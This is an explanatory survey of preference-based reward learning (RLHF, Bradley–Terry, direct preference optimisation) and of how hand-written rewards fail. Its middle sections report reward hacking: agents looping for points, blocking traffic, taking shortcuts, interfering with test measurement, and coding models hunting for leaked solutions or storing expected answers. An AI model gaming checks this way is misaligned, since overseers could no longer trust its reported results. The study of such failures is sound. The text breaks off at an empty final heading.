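# Learning what people want from their choices instead of writing a reward function for AI agents

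## Writing a reward by hand and learning one from choices

Preference-based reward learning is a family of methods for setting an artificial agent's goal. People choose the behaviour they prefer from each pair they are shown, and a program fits a scoring rule to their choices. The methods belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Programmers traditionally wrote the scoring rule by hand. Developers of language models now rely heavily on people's choices instead, an approach called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

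### A robot that clears a table

A household robot clearing the table after dinner receives an observation many times a second (camera images, the angles of its joints, the force on its gripper) and responds with an action, which is a set of motor commands. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. A trajectory is the full sequence of observations and actions, from the first plate to the last, and a segment is a short piece of that sequence, such as two seconds of it. A reward function gives a number to each observation and action, and the return is the sum of those numbers along a trajectory. Researchers often shrink later rewards slightly so that the sum stays finite when a task has no end. Training adjusts the policy to make the return large.

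A programmer's first attempt at a reward for clearing a table might give 1 point whenever an object leaves the table and subtract 0.01 for every second. With ten objects on the table, a robot that carries them to the kitchen in five minutes scores 10 − 3 = 7. A robot that sweeps them all onto the floor in ten seconds scores 9.9. A robot that lifts one cup and sets it down again every two seconds gains 0.98 each time, so it passes both of the others in under half a minute and can keep gaining points indefinitely.

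The programmer can change the rule to reward only objects that reach the sink, count each object once and subtract 5 for a breakage. The new rule still doesn't account for a guest who hasn't finished her wine, leftovers worth keeping or a letter lying among the plates. Each new term also needs a way to measure it, and a camera above the table can't show whether a glass in the sink has cracked. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) uses table-cleaning as an example of a task with no obvious reward function, and points out that the reward has to be a function of the robot's sensors.

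The true reward is the reward function that would express exactly what the designers want. Nobody has it written down, except in experiments that fix it in advance. A proxy reward is whatever the agent optimises instead, such as the points-per-object rule or a reward learned from people's choices. Reward hacking is when an agent scores highly on the proxy but badly on the true reward, as the sweeping robot does.

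### The two claims

Much of the case for preference learning rests on the claims that writing a reward by hand gets harder as agents can do more, and that learning it from people's choices helps. Christiano and colleagues argued that many tasks have goals that are complex, poorly defined or hard to specify, and that an agent trained on a simple approximation of such a goal will often satisfy the reward function but not the people who wrote it. They wanted a method that would work for tasks in which people can recognise good behaviour but can't demonstrate it, and that would let non-experts teach the agent without spending much time.

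*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), a research agenda on how AI might lead to human extinction, compares instructing an AI system to instructing an employee. A chief executive who asks an employee to help raise profits assumes that the employee will not plot to have her replaced by someone more effective, or hack a competitor's bank account. She could never list everything she hopes the employee will not do, so the employee has to work out her preferences from context. Critch and Krueger then imagine a highly capable factory-management system told to make as many paperclips as possible. Taking the order too literally would be catastrophic, but a system that made no paperclips would soon be replaced by another. They propose preference learning as one way to strike the balance, though they express doubt that present methods could capture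 preferences in enough detail to direct very powerful systems safely.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024) begin the abstract of their theoretical paper, *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, by saying that as agents' behaviour grows more sophisticated, "manually encoding human preferences to guide these agents becomes ever more challenging". They present learning from choice data as the suggested remedy, then ask what model of human choice such an agent should use.

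None of these papers measured the growing difficulty. They assumed it and supported it with examples and citations. The claim could also mean two things. One is that more capable agents get more complicated jobs, which need longer rules. The other is that the job stays the same, but a better agent finds behaviour that the programmer never imagined. For example, a clumsy robot that never discovered sweeping might have earned its 7 points as intended, and its programmer would have thought the reward function was good.

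The second claim compares learned rewards with handwritten ones. A learned reward is useful if it is a better proxy for the true reward than the one a person would have written with the same effort, even if it is not an exact match.

### From choices to scores

The method starts by collecting people's choices. Christiano and colleagues showed people two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. People could also answer that the clips were equally good or that they could not compare them. If they could not compare them, the program discarded the pair. For a language model, people usually compare two answers to the same prompt.

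The next step is to fit a learned reward, typically a neural network that takes an observation and an action and outputs a number. Training adjusts the network until its scores predict the recorded choices. The last step is to find behaviour that the network scores highly. Christiano and colleagues ran all the steps at the same time, so people kept judging new behaviour as the policy changed.

Fitting needs an assumption about how scores turn into choices, and the standard one is the Bradley–Terry model. Write R(A) for the learned rewards summed over segment A, and R(B) for the same sum over segment B. Then

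P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

which is the same as 1 / (1 + exp(−[R(A) − R(B)])), the logistic function of the difference. If the summed rewards are 3 and 1, the difference is 2 and the model predicts that people will choose A with probability 0.88. Add 5 to both sums and they become 8 and 6. The difference is still 2 and the probability is still 0.88, so no quantity of choices between these segments could distinguish the two sets of scores. Christiano and colleagues therefore shifted their learned rewards to have a mean of zero, a convention that costs nothing because the data leave the level open.

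Multiplying the scores does change the probabilities. Doubling them from 3 and 1 to 6 and 2 raises the probability of choosing the higher-scored option to 0.98. The model thus treats consistency as strength of preference. A large gap in score means that people almost always choose the higher-scored option, but they may not care a great deal about the choice.

To fit the network, a program minimises the cross-entropy loss, summed over all recorded pairs:

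loss = −Σ [μ(A) log P(A preferred to B) + μ(B) log P(B preferred to A)]

Here μ(A) is 1 and μ(B) is 0 if the person chose A, the values are swapped if the person chose B, and both are one half for a tie. In the example, choosing A adds 0.13 to the loss and choosing B adds 2.13. The unexpected choice, B, also has about seven times as much effect on the scores. That makes the fit sensitive to accidental answers, which Christiano and colleagues allowed for by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. Under that assumption, the predicted probability of A falls from 0.88 to 0.84, and no prediction can exceed 0.95. The partial return R is a further simplification because it ignores what the person expects to happen after the clip ends.

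### Handwriting, roast pork and chess

Psychologists and statisticians had these methods long before anyone trained an agent with them. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone sought to measure qualities that cannot be measured directly, such as the excellence of handwriting or a child's drawing. He supposed that a person's impression of each specimen fluctuates from one occasion to the next, so the better specimen wins most comparisons but not all of them. The proportion of wins then determines how far apart the two lie on a scale. In his simplest case, impressions of each specimen vary independently and follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation. A specimen that wins 84% of the time then sits about 1.4 standard deviations above its rival. Thurstone set the zero of the scale at an arbitrary specimen because the comparisons do not determine it.

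Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their version in 1952. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, traced his interest to the testing of tastes and smells, where people judge better with only a few samples at a time. In one of the 1952 examples, two judges tasted roast pork from pigs raised on three diets, and each judge compared every pair of diets five times. The first judge preferred diet one in one of its ten comparisons, and the second preferred it in seven. When Bradley and Terry pooled the data, diet one came last, although it was the second judge's favourite.

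Ernst Zermelo used the formula to rate chess players in the late 1920s, before Bradley and Terry. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects well over a dozen separate derivations of it. The best known is R. Duncan Luce's from 1959, which starts from the axiom that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is on offer. Thurstone's model uses a normal curve instead of Bradley and Terry's logistic one. The difference seldom matters in practice, and Hamilton and colleagues report that the fitted models are usually very similar.

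In the pork test, each diet had its own score, estimated from the comparisons that included it. When the same formula is used in AI, the learned reward instead computes a score from the content of a segment, so it also scores behaviour that nobody has compared with anything. The method would be useless for a robot without this extrapolation, because people can judge only a small fraction of what the robot might do. But the extrapolated scores aren't based directly on human judgements of that behaviour.

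### Why ask for choices

People could also teach an agent by demonstrating the task. The agent could copy them or infer a reward function that would explain what they did (inverse reinforcement learning). This might work well for clearing a table, but Christiano and colleagues noted that it fails for behaviour that people cannot perform, such as moving a body with many joints and a shape unlike their own. Judging takes less skill than demonstrating. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on current practice, Lambert argues that people can reliably tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one.

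People could also rate each behaviour on a numerical scale. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) described an early application of the method to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. In first trials, they found that people struggled to make fine distinctions consistently when giving absolute scores. On artificial tasks, comparisons proved almost as useful as numerical scores. Comparisons can also separate items that get the same rating on a coarse scale. For example, people might rate two tidy robots "good" but still clearly prefer one.

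A reward learned only from choices has no zero point to separate good outcomes from bad ones. In a statistical review, *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, Cattelan (2012) observed that two people can make identical choices even if one likes every item and the other dislikes them all. A person who compares a clip of two broken plates with a clip of three will choose the first, but the recorded choice doesn't show that both were unacceptable. Finding the zero point requires further assumptions or a different kind of question.

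Lambert reports that almost everyone who trains language models on preferences still reduces the data to pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer, and keeps ratings separately. Developers can also train on a verifiable reward when a program can check the result, as with a mathematical answer or code that has a test suite. Lambert says they turn to preferences when there is no right answer.

### Putting the scores to work

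A learned reward is most often used for reinforcement learning. The agent acts, the reward network scores what it did, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The reward can also be used to choose among options without changing the policy. A robot can simulate a hundred plans for the next few seconds and carry out the one with the highest score, and a language model can draft sixteen answers and return the one with the highest score. A third approach, direct preference optimisation, fits the policy to people's choices without training a separate reward network. Its derivation depends on the KL penalty used in the reinforcement learning approach.

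A learned reward is reliable only for behaviour similar to what people compared. Ziegler and colleagues trained a language model to continue stories in a cheerful tone, using a product-review classifier in place of human judges. When nothing limited how far the model could stray, it produced strings of words such as "instantly" and "easily", which the classifier rated 99.97% positive.

Their remedy was to subtract a charge for departing from the starting policy. If π is the policy in training, π₀ the policy at the start, x a prompt and y an answer, the agent maximises

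r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

The logarithm is large when the new policy gives an answer much more often than the old one did. Its average over the new policy's answers is the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and β controls how heavily this difference is penalized. Ziegler and colleagues also treated the penalty as part of the goal. They asked people to judge only style, and relied on the starting model to keep the text coherent and on topic. Used this way, the penalty is a second way to specify what the designers want, because it keeps the model's behavior roughly the same in whatever the reward leaves out.

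The best policy under this objective has an exact form, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took as their starting point:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the starting policy gives two answers equally often and their rewards are 3 and 1. With β at 1, the optimal policy gives the better answer 88% of the time. With β at 4 the figure is 62%, and with β at 0.25 it is above 99.9%. A low price lets the policy pile almost everything onto the top-scoring answer, which is fine if the reward is right and bad if it is wrong.

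Rafailov and colleagues then turned the equation round to express the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The awkward term Z(x) depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a comparison share the prompt, so when this expression goes into the Bradley–Terry formula the term cancels, just as the added 5 did. What remains is a loss that involves only the policy and its starting point. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l it is

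loss = −log σ( β log [π(w|x) / π₀(w|x)] − β log [π(l|x) / π₀(l|x)] )

where σ is the logistic function. If training has doubled the probability of w and halved that of l, and β is 1, the policy implies that people prefer w with probability 0.8. Ordinary gradient descent on recorded pairs does the rest, with no reward network and no fresh answers to sample during training.

Direct preference optimisation still includes the penalty, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes as implicit in the loss, through the comparison with the starting policy. The method also still involves a reward, since any policy trained this way defines one. It therefore inherits the Bradley–Terry assumption and the defects of the choices it learns from.

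### What each kind of evidence can show

Recorded failures of hand-written rewards show that such failures happen, and often why. They are poor evidence of how common failure is, because few people write up a reward function that worked. A failure on its own also does not show that a learned reward would have done better. Unlike experiments, mathematical proofs can cover agents that nobody has built yet, but they apply only as far as their assumptions hold for the people who actually design rewards and make choices. Studies of how people choose test those assumptions directly, but they don't show what an agent would do with the resulting errors.

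In simulated experiments, researchers can measure an agent's success against a true reward that they choose and hide from the agent. The choices come either from people or from a simulated chooser, a program that answers comparisons using that reward. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that their method would be useful in practice only where no reward is known. In those situations, they could only ask people to judge how well the agent had met a goal described in words. Success is therefore easiest to measure on tasks for which someone has already written a reward, and these may not resemble the tasks for which nobody can.

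Deployed language models are used by large numbers of real people on the tasks that matter, but there is no true reward to check them against, and developers change many things at once between models. Asking people whether they like the result is only a limited check. Ziegler and colleagues hired the same pool of workers to train their models and to grade them, a practice they called "perilous". Good grades showed that the model had learned to satisfy those workers' judgements, but not whether the judgements captured what the researchers cared about.

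## Recorded cases and experiments in which hand-written rewards failed

### The boat race and the cleaning robot

In the computer game CoastRunners, players race speedboats and score points by hitting targets along the route, but progress around the course doesn't directly earn points. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes a reinforcement learning agent that the company trained on this score. Clark and Amodei had assumed that an agent with a high score would also race well. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same targets each time they reappeared. According to Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025), the boat crashed, caught fire and went the wrong way, yet scored about 20% more than human players without finishing the race.

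Google DeepMind (2020) traced the CoastRunners failure to reward shaping, which means adding rewards for steps on the way to a goal. Designers do this because an agent rewarded only at the finish may learn very slowly. Shaping is safe if the added rewards come from a potential, a number attached to each position. The agent gains the rise in potential when it moves forward and loses the same amount when it moves back. A full circle therefore adds nothing (ignoring any discount on later rewards), whereas the targets in CoastRunners gave reward again on every circuit.

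A cleaning robot that earns a point for each unit of dirt it collects could dump the dirt and collect it again, much as the table-clearing robot could keep lifting the same cup. Nobody seems to have built this robot. Explainers such as *What is reward hacking?* present a similar one as a hypothetical example, whereas the boat race happened.

Clark and Amodei described one agent in one game, so we can't tell much from the boat race about whether more capable agents make the problem worse. To find out, someone would have to keep a faulty reward fixed, vary the agent's abilities and measure the true reward each time.

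### One faulty reward, many agents

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt ran the first systematic experiment on misspecified rewards. They used four simulated environments: cars on a highway, a government's response to COVID-19, an insulin controller for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. For each, they chose a true reward, wrote deliberately faulty proxies for it, trained agents on the proxies, and scored the results by the true reward.

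The proxy rewards had three kinds of fault. In misweighting, the proxy includes the right considerations but weights one too lightly or too heavily. In an ontological fault, it measures the wrong quantity for the goal, such as average speed instead of commuting time. In a fault of scope, it measures the right quantity over too small an area. Pan and colleagues then varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment.

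| Environment | Fault in the proxy | Did true reward fall in larger networks? | Was there a sudden drop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for changing lanes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Health costs given too little weight | No | No |
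| COVID-19 | Political costs left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Smooth movement given too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Insulin | Medical risk replaces the patient's costs | Yes | No |

The sudden drops in true reward are the most worrying result. In one traffic task, an agent controlled cars that were joining a highway from a ramp. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other drivers slightly. Beyond a certain size, the networks stopped their cars on the ramp instead. Stopping a car can raise the average speed. Suppose 19 cars slow from 30 to 25 metres per second to let one more in, so that all 20 average 25. If the last car stops instead, the others stay at 30 and the average is 28.5, but the stopped car never reaches its destination. Pan and colleagues call such a change a phase transition. The proxy reward jumps while the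 true reward falls sharply, and results from smaller networks give little warning.

The other tests of capability gave similar results, though some effects were smaller. When Pan and colleagues let the traffic agent choose its acceleration more finely, the true reward fell while the proxy reward barely moved. When they gave the COVID-19 agent better information by increasing the rate of random testing, the true reward fell slightly. In Riverraid, they trained an agent for longer on a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement. The true reward rose at first and then declined, although making the network larger had done no harm under the same proxy.

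The proxy and the true reward were positively correlated in most of the cases, including some in which the agent exploited the difference, so checking that the two usually agree would not have been enough to avoid these failures. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect harmful policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy, usually a smaller one. Each of their three detectors scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%.

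Some of the failures depend on a debatable choice of true reward. In the insulin task, larger networks kept the patient safer but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because they assumed a patient who needs the cheapest treatment, with insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350. Many patients would prefer the larger networks' treatment. The researchers also chose the reward faults themselves, so five failures in nine doesn't show how often real designers go wrong.

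The experiment still supports one reading of the claim that rewards get harder to write. The task stayed the same, but as the agent improved, a fault in the reward that had been harmless became harmful. A designer with a stronger agent would therefore have needed a more accurate reward to get the same result.

### What designers write

Researchers have also examined rewards that were not deliberately made faulty. Knox, Allievi and colleagues audited 19 published papers on teaching cars to drive by reinforcement learning in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021). They studied ten in detail and had to write to request missing information about nine of them, because only one paper had fully described its task.

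The simplest check compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. The total reward could be calculated for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those nine gave the crashing car a higher total.

A stricter check asks how often a car could crash before its designers would do better to leave it parked. If p is the share of trips that succeed, the break-even point is where

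total(parked) = p × total(arrival) + (1 − p) × total(crash)

Suppose that a 10-kilometre trip earns 100 points, a crash costs 100 and a parked car gets 0. A crash halfway then totals 50 − 100 = −50, and the equation gives p = 1/3. A car that crashes on two trips out of three, or once every 10 kilometres, is as good as a parked one. To insist on a million kilometres between crashes, the designer would have to set the penalty at 10 million points. Few people would guess that number. None of the nine published functions demanded safer driving than Knox and colleagues' estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17, and the strictest would have accepted about 2,000 times as many crashes. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real safety standards don't apply.)

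Low crash penalties have a practical purpose, since an agent that is still learning crashes constantly and a huge penalty may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. However, all eight teams that described how they designed their rewards had used trial and error, adjusting the reward until the agent drove acceptably. Knox and colleagues saw no loopholes as blatant as the lagoon, and they suspect that this tuning had removed them. But tuning can remove only the loopholes that the current agent finds, and later agents may find others.

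Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, observed 30 people who each had an hour to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The participants came from four American research universities and had studied or used reinforcement learning. Seventeen were doctoral students, 7 were advanced undergraduates, and the rest were master's students and one postdoctoral researcher. The agent had to avoid hunger for as many of its 200 steps as possible. It could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and at each step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again.

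The reward consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Giving the agent 1 point whenever it was not hungry would have been correct, and the available algorithms could learn from it, but 97% of the participants added other rewards or penalties. Booth and colleagues computed the best possible behaviour under each submitted reward and found that 53% of the rewards failed to express the task in at least one layout of food and water. 83% of the rewards worked when food and water were in adjacent corners, compared with 47% when they were in opposite corners.

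One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and gave it a reward of 1, while being both was worst and got −1. Being hungry but not thirsty got 0.3, and being thirsty but not hungry got −0.35. Each number looks reasonable for a single moment, but the best policy under these rewards was to stay beside the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 a step. Most participants (83%) judged states one at a time in this way, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up.

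Trial and error can also overfit a reward to the algorithm used to test it. Of 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms. This is a loose test of overfitting, since doing worse under any one algorithm was enough to count. Booth and colleagues found stronger evidence when they trained agents on 5,196 different rewards. Changing a single setting, such as how heavily the algorithm discounts the future, almost completely changed the rewards' ranking, with rank correlations between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 would mean an identical order.

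The grid is a single toy problem, and an hour is a short time. But the grid is also far simpler than driving, and people who couldn't set four numbers correctly would be unlikely to do better with forty. Pairwise comparisons can help designers catch such errors, as the parked car example shows. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a formal score for how well a reward function matches a person's preferences over behaviour, and warns that the score will be misleading if the stated preferences are inaccurate.

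Designers can also ask a language model to write the reward. Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Reward World Models*, had DeepSeek-V3.2 write reward code for simulated robot hands from a task description and the simulator's source code. When the model had no further help, robots trained on its rewards almost never succeeded at the hardest tasks, such as lifting a pot with both hands. A bonus for lifting speed seemed relevant but made the training signal so noisy that learning collapsed. In another task, the code rewarded open scissors, and the agent held them slightly open to collect points without doing what the designers wanted. This was reward hacking, unlike the pot task, where the robot failed to learn.

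Success at lifting the pot rose to 87% when Yang and colleagues gave the language model a map of which reward terms had mattered in other tasks. Rival methods train a robot on each draft reward, measure its success and then have the reward revised. Each round takes about an hour on eight data-centre chips. Both approaches need a success measure that somebody has already written. They save work when success is easy to measure but slow to learn from, and they help little when nobody can define success in code.

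### Language models under programmatic rewards

By 2026 researchers were looking for the same failures in language models that play games, use tools and write software. DeepMind researchers published the AI Safety Gridworlds in 2017. These are small puzzles in which the agent sees one reward while a hidden score measures how well it does what the designers wanted. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the puzzles into text. One is a simplified boat race in which the agent gets points for crossing arrows around a track in the right direction.

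Without special training, GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth over one arrow and averaged 12.7 on the hidden score, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and averaged 48.4. Çağatan and Zhao treat the back-and-forth movement as reward hacking, but GPT-5-mini also earned less of the visible reward (9.4 against 24.1), so it hardly exploited that reward. Their prompts also didn't state the goal. When they told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0.

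The training experiments gave clearer results. Çağatan and Zhao trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the visible reward. In the boat race, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models both settled into the loop, scoring about 22 points on the visible reward and almost none on the hidden score. The untrained models showed no such gap. In another puzzle, the visible reward penalizes a shortcut only while a supervisor is present, but the hidden score always penalizes it. Two of three runs at 7 billion parameters reached about 25 visible and 10 hidden points. Runs at 14 billion, which stopped early for lack of money, reached about 40 and 25. The gap was about 15 points at both sizes, but the larger model had a better hidden score, unlike the larger networks in Pan and colleagues' traffic tasks.

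Other recent studies test models after training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit a faulty reward during training, from cases where a trained model exploits a badly specified task. Habits from training may well cause the later behaviour, but this is hard to prove by experimenting on a trained model.

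The best attempt to isolate the role of training is a comparison of two DeepSeek models. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step jobs in data processing, log analysis and software. Each job could be solved honestly, but also allowed shortcuts such as skipping required steps or interfering with how results were measured. DeepSeek-V3, which learned mainly from example answers after its initial training, took shortcuts in 0.6% of cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero has the same architecture and initial training, but was then trained by reinforcement learning with rewards computed by a program. It took shortcuts in 13.9% of cases (95% confidence interval 10.0% to 18.5%), and its rate was higher than DeepSeek-V3's in all four families of tasks.

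The two models differ in everything that happened after their initial training, so reinforcement learning is the likely cause but not a proven one. It also doesn't always lead to high rates of shortcuts. Claude Opus 4.5, whose training included reinforcement learning as one part of a broader process, took no shortcuts on the standard tasks and completed more of them (88.5%) than any other model. OpenAI's o3 completed nearly as many (87.9%) but took shortcuts in 11.8% of cases, so general ability evidently doesn't determine how often a model takes shortcuts.

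Difficulty had a more consistent effect. Thaman roughly doubled the number of steps the honest work took and left the opportunities to cheat unchanged. Shortcut rates rose in all 13 models, from zero to 1.2% in Claude Opus 4.5 and from 11.8% to 19.6% in o3. Better protection of the tests and files cut the average rate from 6.5% to 0.8% with almost no loss of completed tasks, so a designer can repair some programmatic rewards without asking anyone for preferences.

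Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, found a similar pattern in newer coding models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3. Developers train such models on test suites because a program can score any number of attempts without human judges. Gui selected 20 difficult repairs to large open-source projects and put the published solutions out of the models' reach. Nearly every model searched for the solution anyway, usually after an honest attempt had stalled. The models rarely did this on easy problems. Gui believes they learned to search for solutions in training environments that leaked the answers. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment included no training that could test it.

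### Smaller gaps in stronger models

The main evidence that stronger models behave better comes from Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*. They asked coding agents to build 30 complete programs, from a data-format reader of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see tests of individual features. A hidden set of tests combined the same features, as real users would, without adding any requirements. Zhao and colleagues define the reward hacking gap as

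gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Almost every model passed nearly all the visible tests. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, passed more of the hidden tests, which narrowed the gap between their visible and hidden pass rates, but even the strongest models had some gap. This appears to contradict Pan and colleagues, who found that larger networks often did worse by the true reward.

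Much of the conflict arises because the gap includes failures that aren't deliberate cheating. If every model passes about 100% of the visible tests, the gap is the share of hidden tests that it fails, so a model that writes better programs will have a smaller gap whether or not it tries to cheat. One agent wrote a database program with separate code for each type of query. The program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden tests because the pieces didn't work together. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking but acknowledge that it wasn't deliberate. They found that deliberate exploits were rare.

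The two experiments also use different kinds of proxy. In SpecBench, a correct program passes all the visible tests, so the intended solution gets the highest possible score, and a stronger model is more likely to be able to write it. In the traffic task, blocking the ramp scores higher than the intended behaviour, merging, and a better optimiser is more likely to discover that. More ability can therefore help under one faulty reward and do harm under another. The boat race and the invalid rewards in Booth and colleagues' study are like the traffic task, because even an agent that maximised the reward perfectly would have done the wrong thing.

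SpecBench also agrees with Pan and colleagues where their methods are most similar. More rounds of search for a high visible score, which are roughly equivalent to longer training, did not reliably close the gap between visible and hidden scores, and in some settings widened it. During one search, an agent wrote a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure later replaced it with a program that only stored the expected answers, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Adding visible tests that combined features cut the gap on the database task from 35 percentage points to 9 but increased it by 25 points on the compiler task.

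Among the worst tenth of results, the gap also grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program length, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation. This matters for the other reading of the claim about difficulty, in which more capable agents get bigger jobs. A stronger model may leave a smaller gap on a given program, but its users are likely to ask it for longer programs.

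## Proofs that objectives are harder to specify for more capable agents

### What happens to whatever the reward leaves out

An agent that optimises an incomplete reward will use up whatever the reward leaves out, if doing so raises its score. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when this does serious harm. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and physical limits force trade-offs between them. The agent's reward depends on only some of these attributes.

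In a simple example, two attributes, x and y, share a budget of 100. The true value is √x + √y, so each extra unit of an attribute adds less value than the one before. The proxy reward counts only x. If the world starts at x = y = 50, its true value is 14.1, the maximum for this budget. An agent that can shift 30 units from y to x lowers the true value to 13.4, and one that can shift all 50 lowers it to 10. The proxy is equally incomplete in both cases, but the more capable agent causes more than five times as large a loss in true value.

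The starting point matters too. If the world starts at x = 20 and y = 80, its true value is 13.4, and an agent that shifts 30 units raises it to 14.1. A designer who tested only this agent would think the proxy was good. An agent that can shift all 80 units still ends with a true value of 10.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, but they reward only the first two because well-being in particular is hard to measure. In the model, the true value rises at first, levels off and then falls. Every pair of attributes the designers could reward eventually leaves them worse off than when they started.

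The general theorem covers any fixed reward that rises with the attributes it includes and ignores the rest. With enough optimisation, the true value falls below any given level. This requires every sufficiently large change to the world to be either impossible or undesirable, which is typical when attributes have diminishing returns. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough. The budget example doesn't meet this last condition because y can't fall below zero, so the true value never drops below 10.

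Like Pan and colleagues' traffic experiment, the theorem suggests that a better agent needs a more accurate reward for the same job. But it describes what happens in the limit, so a designer can't use it to predict whether a particular agent will stop improving before the harm begins.

### Proxies that could mislead

A designer might hope to find a simplified reward that is safe however well the agent optimises it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, showed that such rewards are very rare. Write J(π) for the expected return of a policy π. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

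J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

In other words, moving from π to π′ would raise the proxy return and lower the true one.

Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room has a true value of 1 point. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. Rewarding both the attic and the bedroom makes the proxy unhackable, because any plan that scores higher must clean at least one more of those two rooms, and leaving the kitchen dirty can at most cancel that gain.

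Even this proxy becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. A robot that tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic gets a higher proxy return than one that always cleans the kitchen (0.5 versus 0), but a lower true return (0.5 versus 1).

Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats all policies as equally good. A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as the weights. If each policy is a point with these frequencies as its coordinates, a reward divides the space into parallel sheets, and policies on the same sheet have equal expected return. When the sheets of two rewards are tilted relative to each other, the rewards rank some pairs of nearby policies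 in opposite order. Even a small region contains such pairs, so considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy doesn't remove the problem.

The result is different for an agent with a finite list of possible policies, because there are gaps between the points. Skalse and colleagues showed that, for such lists, a proxy can differ from the true reward and still be unhackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects their theorem by adding that the points must not all lie on one line. On a line, a reward can only rank the policies from one end to the other, in reverse, or all equally.

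Capability matters in this argument only because a more capable agent has more policies to choose from. Adding policies can create new disagreements between the proxy and the true reward but can't remove old ones. A proxy that is unhackable for a robot with few options may therefore be hackable for one with more.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledged that the definition is very strict. A single disagreement between the proxy and the true reward makes the proxy hackable, even if the disagreement is small and the agent is unlikely to find it. For example, a dishwashing robot could in principle neglect the dishes and solve climate change, which would score badly on the proxy and very well on the true reward. This makes the proxy hackable, but it is no cause for concern. They also noted that, in practice, developers had usually avoided reward hacking with some care. Skalse and colleagues still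 concluded that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and recommended using them to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy itself before deployment.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) similarly proves that however small an error the designer tolerates, some proxy within that tolerance has a catastrophic optimum. The proof constructs such a proxy by changing the true values only in a tiny area around the worst possible state. Few designers would write such a reward by accident. The paper calls the construction "not particularly natural" and predicts that the most natural proxies will be well aligned if the tolerance is strict.

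### A scale for catastrophe

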